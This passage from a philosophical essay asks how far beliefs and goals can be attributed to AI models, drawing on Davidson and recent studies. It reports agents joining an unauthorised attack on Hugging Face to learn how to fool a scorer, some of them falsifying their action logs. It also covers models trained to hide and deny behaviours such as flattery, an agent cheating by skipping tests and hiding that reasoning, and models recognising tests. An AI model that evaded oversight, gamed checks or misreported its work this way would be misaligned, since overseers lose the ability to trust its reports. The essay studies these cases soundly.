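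Their other experiments, on five models, showed that responses were unstable more generally. Reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a vote where the individual's interest conflicted with the group's. It tested each of 82 models 20 times on each of two logically equivalent descriptions of the vote. The models chose one option in 4.3% of trials under the first description and 68.8% under the second.

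If desires are dispositions to act, as on Stalnaker's definition, a model's preferences should also affect what it does outside such surveys. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a condition of this kind. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won a competition. Sometimes the outcome ranked high in that model's preferences and sometimes low.

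A panel of other language models compared the entries without being told the promised outcomes. Excluding ties, the panel chose the entry written for the high-ranking outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries were capable of doing better, since the entry written after a direct appeal to make an effort was chosen 76.8% of the time.

Perhaps the models ranked the outcomes sincerely but did not believe the sponsor would pay. One result counts against this explanation, because when success would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor, as if the models were holding back. However, Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so mentioning one might have lowered the quality of the writing even if the models did not believe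 the money would be paid. On present evidence, forced choices reveal a stable ranking within one question format but are weak evidence of a goal that the model would work towards elsewhere.

### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody knows the right answer when checking an attribution to an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a trait they have chosen, then testing whether others can identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded.

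Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or showing secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that displayed it, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the versions not to admit to it. An AI agent acted as the investigator, questioning each version and submitting ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if one guess was right.

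The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful addition was a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text. It raised the rate to 58.0%. Methods that read or altered activations helped somewhat with certain versions trained on documents, but hardly at all with those trained on conversations. An intervention meant to make the models more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

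At these rates, an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor finds a hidden behaviour 58% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. If he starts out thinking there is an even chance of one and finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.42 / 1.42, or about 0.30.

Deliberately giving a model a behaviour also does not show which goal, if any, produces it. A version that flatters every user might have the goal of being liked or of selling something, or it might praise users out of habit, without any goal. The investigator can be right that the model flatters users even if nobody knows which of these explanations is true.

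### What motivated the agents in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), judges that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and sets aside the explanation that the agents mainly wanted the answers.

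Days before the attack, the agents already had a way to produce answers. According to METR, they had discovered a general method within hours. They also believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer obtained improperly, and many were confident that their task could not be solved honestly. Agents with these beliefs would have had little use for stolen answers, an obvious target for test-takers, but good reason to learn how the scorer worked.

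METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers would probably have counted. The agents' belief about the scorer was false, and someone who attributed only true beliefs to them could not explain why they went to so much trouble. Davidson held that interpreters need the notion of belief for this kind of case.

The engineer's undercutting defeater does not apply here, because METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Other doubts remain. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. These were too many to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators saw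 only small-scale trials of this technique but could not rule out that they had missed others. They did not notice the agents showing a similar interest in falsifying their written reasoning.

"The attack" may not have had a single motive either. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in his summary that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how to fool the scorer. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and credentials. METR adds that agents were generally inclined to help one another.

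Researchers could test the judgement directly by telling similar agents that the scorer looked only at the final answer. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should then lose interest in the attack, while agents that wanted answers for some other purpose should not. METR could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, so it based its conclusion on what the agents did and wrote in the original situation.

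### How much weight do a model's own words deserve?

People often find out what others want by asking them. Davidson's "First Person Authority" (1984) offers an explanation of why this works. Suppose a man sincerely says "The bridge is safe." If he holds this sentence true and knows what he means by it, he knows what he believes. A listener may also know that he holds it true, but she has to work out what he means and could get it wrong. Davidson argues that she must presume he generally knows what he means, since otherwise there would be nothing for her to interpret.

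This authority depends on the speaker's holding the sentence true, and whether a chatbot holds true the sentences it prints is in doubt. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained show how the presumption can fail. At first they often admitted to their hidden behaviours when asked directly, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were aware of them. After they were trained not to confess, the models were likely to deny a behaviour whether or not they had it, so a denial was hardly evidence that the behaviour was absent. Anyone who knows a model's training history may therefore have an undercutting defeater for the model's reports about itself.

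Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan tested a model's self-report against a setting they controlled. They asked the model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. They proposed that a model introspects, in a lightweight sense, if its report depends on the internal state it describes. Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that the model may have inferred its temperature from the text it had produced, as it could have done with another system's text. People who introspect don't have to work out whose mental state they are reporting. She also argues that models lack the lasting subject that introspection requires, and that the lightweight definition covers many systems that merely regulate themselves.

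Whether a report tells the engineer something new matters more to her than whether it is true introspection. If the agent arrives at "I was trying to help" by rereading its own transcript, she could have drawn the same conclusion herself. The report is independent evidence only if it depends on something that isn't in the transcript. She could test this by altering an internal state without changing the transcript and seeing whether the agent's reports change to match.

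Written reasoning deserves more attention because it comes before the action and may help produce it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping a program's tests. They also found that penalising such thoughts too strongly can teach a model to leave them out and cheat anyway. Written reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence when developers have not trained the model on how its reasoning looks. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid such training, which supports METR's reliance on the agents' reasoning, though models may still omit or misdescribe what influenced them.

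Good behaviour loses much of its value as evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose the engineer's agent had left the tests alone. On her original figures, a helpful agent does this 95% of the time and a score-seeking one 40%, so the probability that it aims to help would rise from 0.8 to 0.90. But if a score-seeking agent can tell that it is being tested, it might behave well 90% of the time, and the probability would then rise only to 0.81.

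A model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face agents knew that a scorer would assess their work, and looked for ways to make the record fit what they thought it would check. In the study of Claude with the Jacobian lens, the word "fake" appeared among the model's internal states while it read a staged scenario. Cheating in a recognised test is still evidence about a model's aims, although the model may have thought that nothing real was at stake.

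### When to stop looking for reasons

An interpreter determined to find a model rational can usually invent a belief or desire that makes sense of what it did. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this problem to one social scientists have long faced in studying unfamiliar cultures. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist methods developed for that work can help us decide when a model's behaviour really is irrational and needs a non-rational explanation.

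Models voted differently when the same vote was described in two logically equivalent ways. This looks like a mistake, but it is worth first checking whether the models had a good reason to choose differently. The best choice in such a vote can depend on what others are likely to do, and a description that stresses cooperation may be a reason to expect others to cooperate and to join them. One could test this explanation by telling the models how the others will vote. If the wording still changed the models' choices, the explanation would have failed.

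Calling the model irrational at that point still credits it with beliefs and desires. For Davidson, someone can be irrational only if their attitudes mostly make sense together, because a particular attitude can fail to fit only if most of the others do fit. We would therefore expect an irrational model to show some grasp of the standard it has violated. When someone points out that the two descriptions are equivalent, it should at least sometimes see the conflict and try to resolve it.

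Friedman and Duede mention an intermediate possibility about belief. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs come in fragments, each guiding behaviour in certain contexts. A model might similarly believe one thing when it answers questions and another when it writes code, and be fairly consistent within each context. This description is useful if an observer can say in advance which belief goes with which context, but not if she has to add a new fragment for every surprising answer, because then she is only listing the answers.

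We shouldn't explain a particular failure by a model's beliefs and desires when a simpler account predicts it better. For example, we don't need to attribute a strange belief about spelling to a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", because the way the software divides words into tokens explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. The mistake doesn't count against attributing other beliefs to the model, any more than a person's colour-blindness counts against attributing beliefs about geometry to her.

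Suppose a coding agent keeps sending a command to delete a report, although every directory listing shows that the report is gone. The agent may suspect that the listings are out of date. If so, it should stop once it has reliable evidence that they are current. If it accepts this evidence and agrees that the command is pointless, but still sends it again, we can fairly call it irrational, provided that the rest of its work responds to evidence and serves its task. But if it repeats the command whatever the listings show and whatever the user asks for, saying that it wants to delete the report adds no predictions to saying that it is stuck in a loop.
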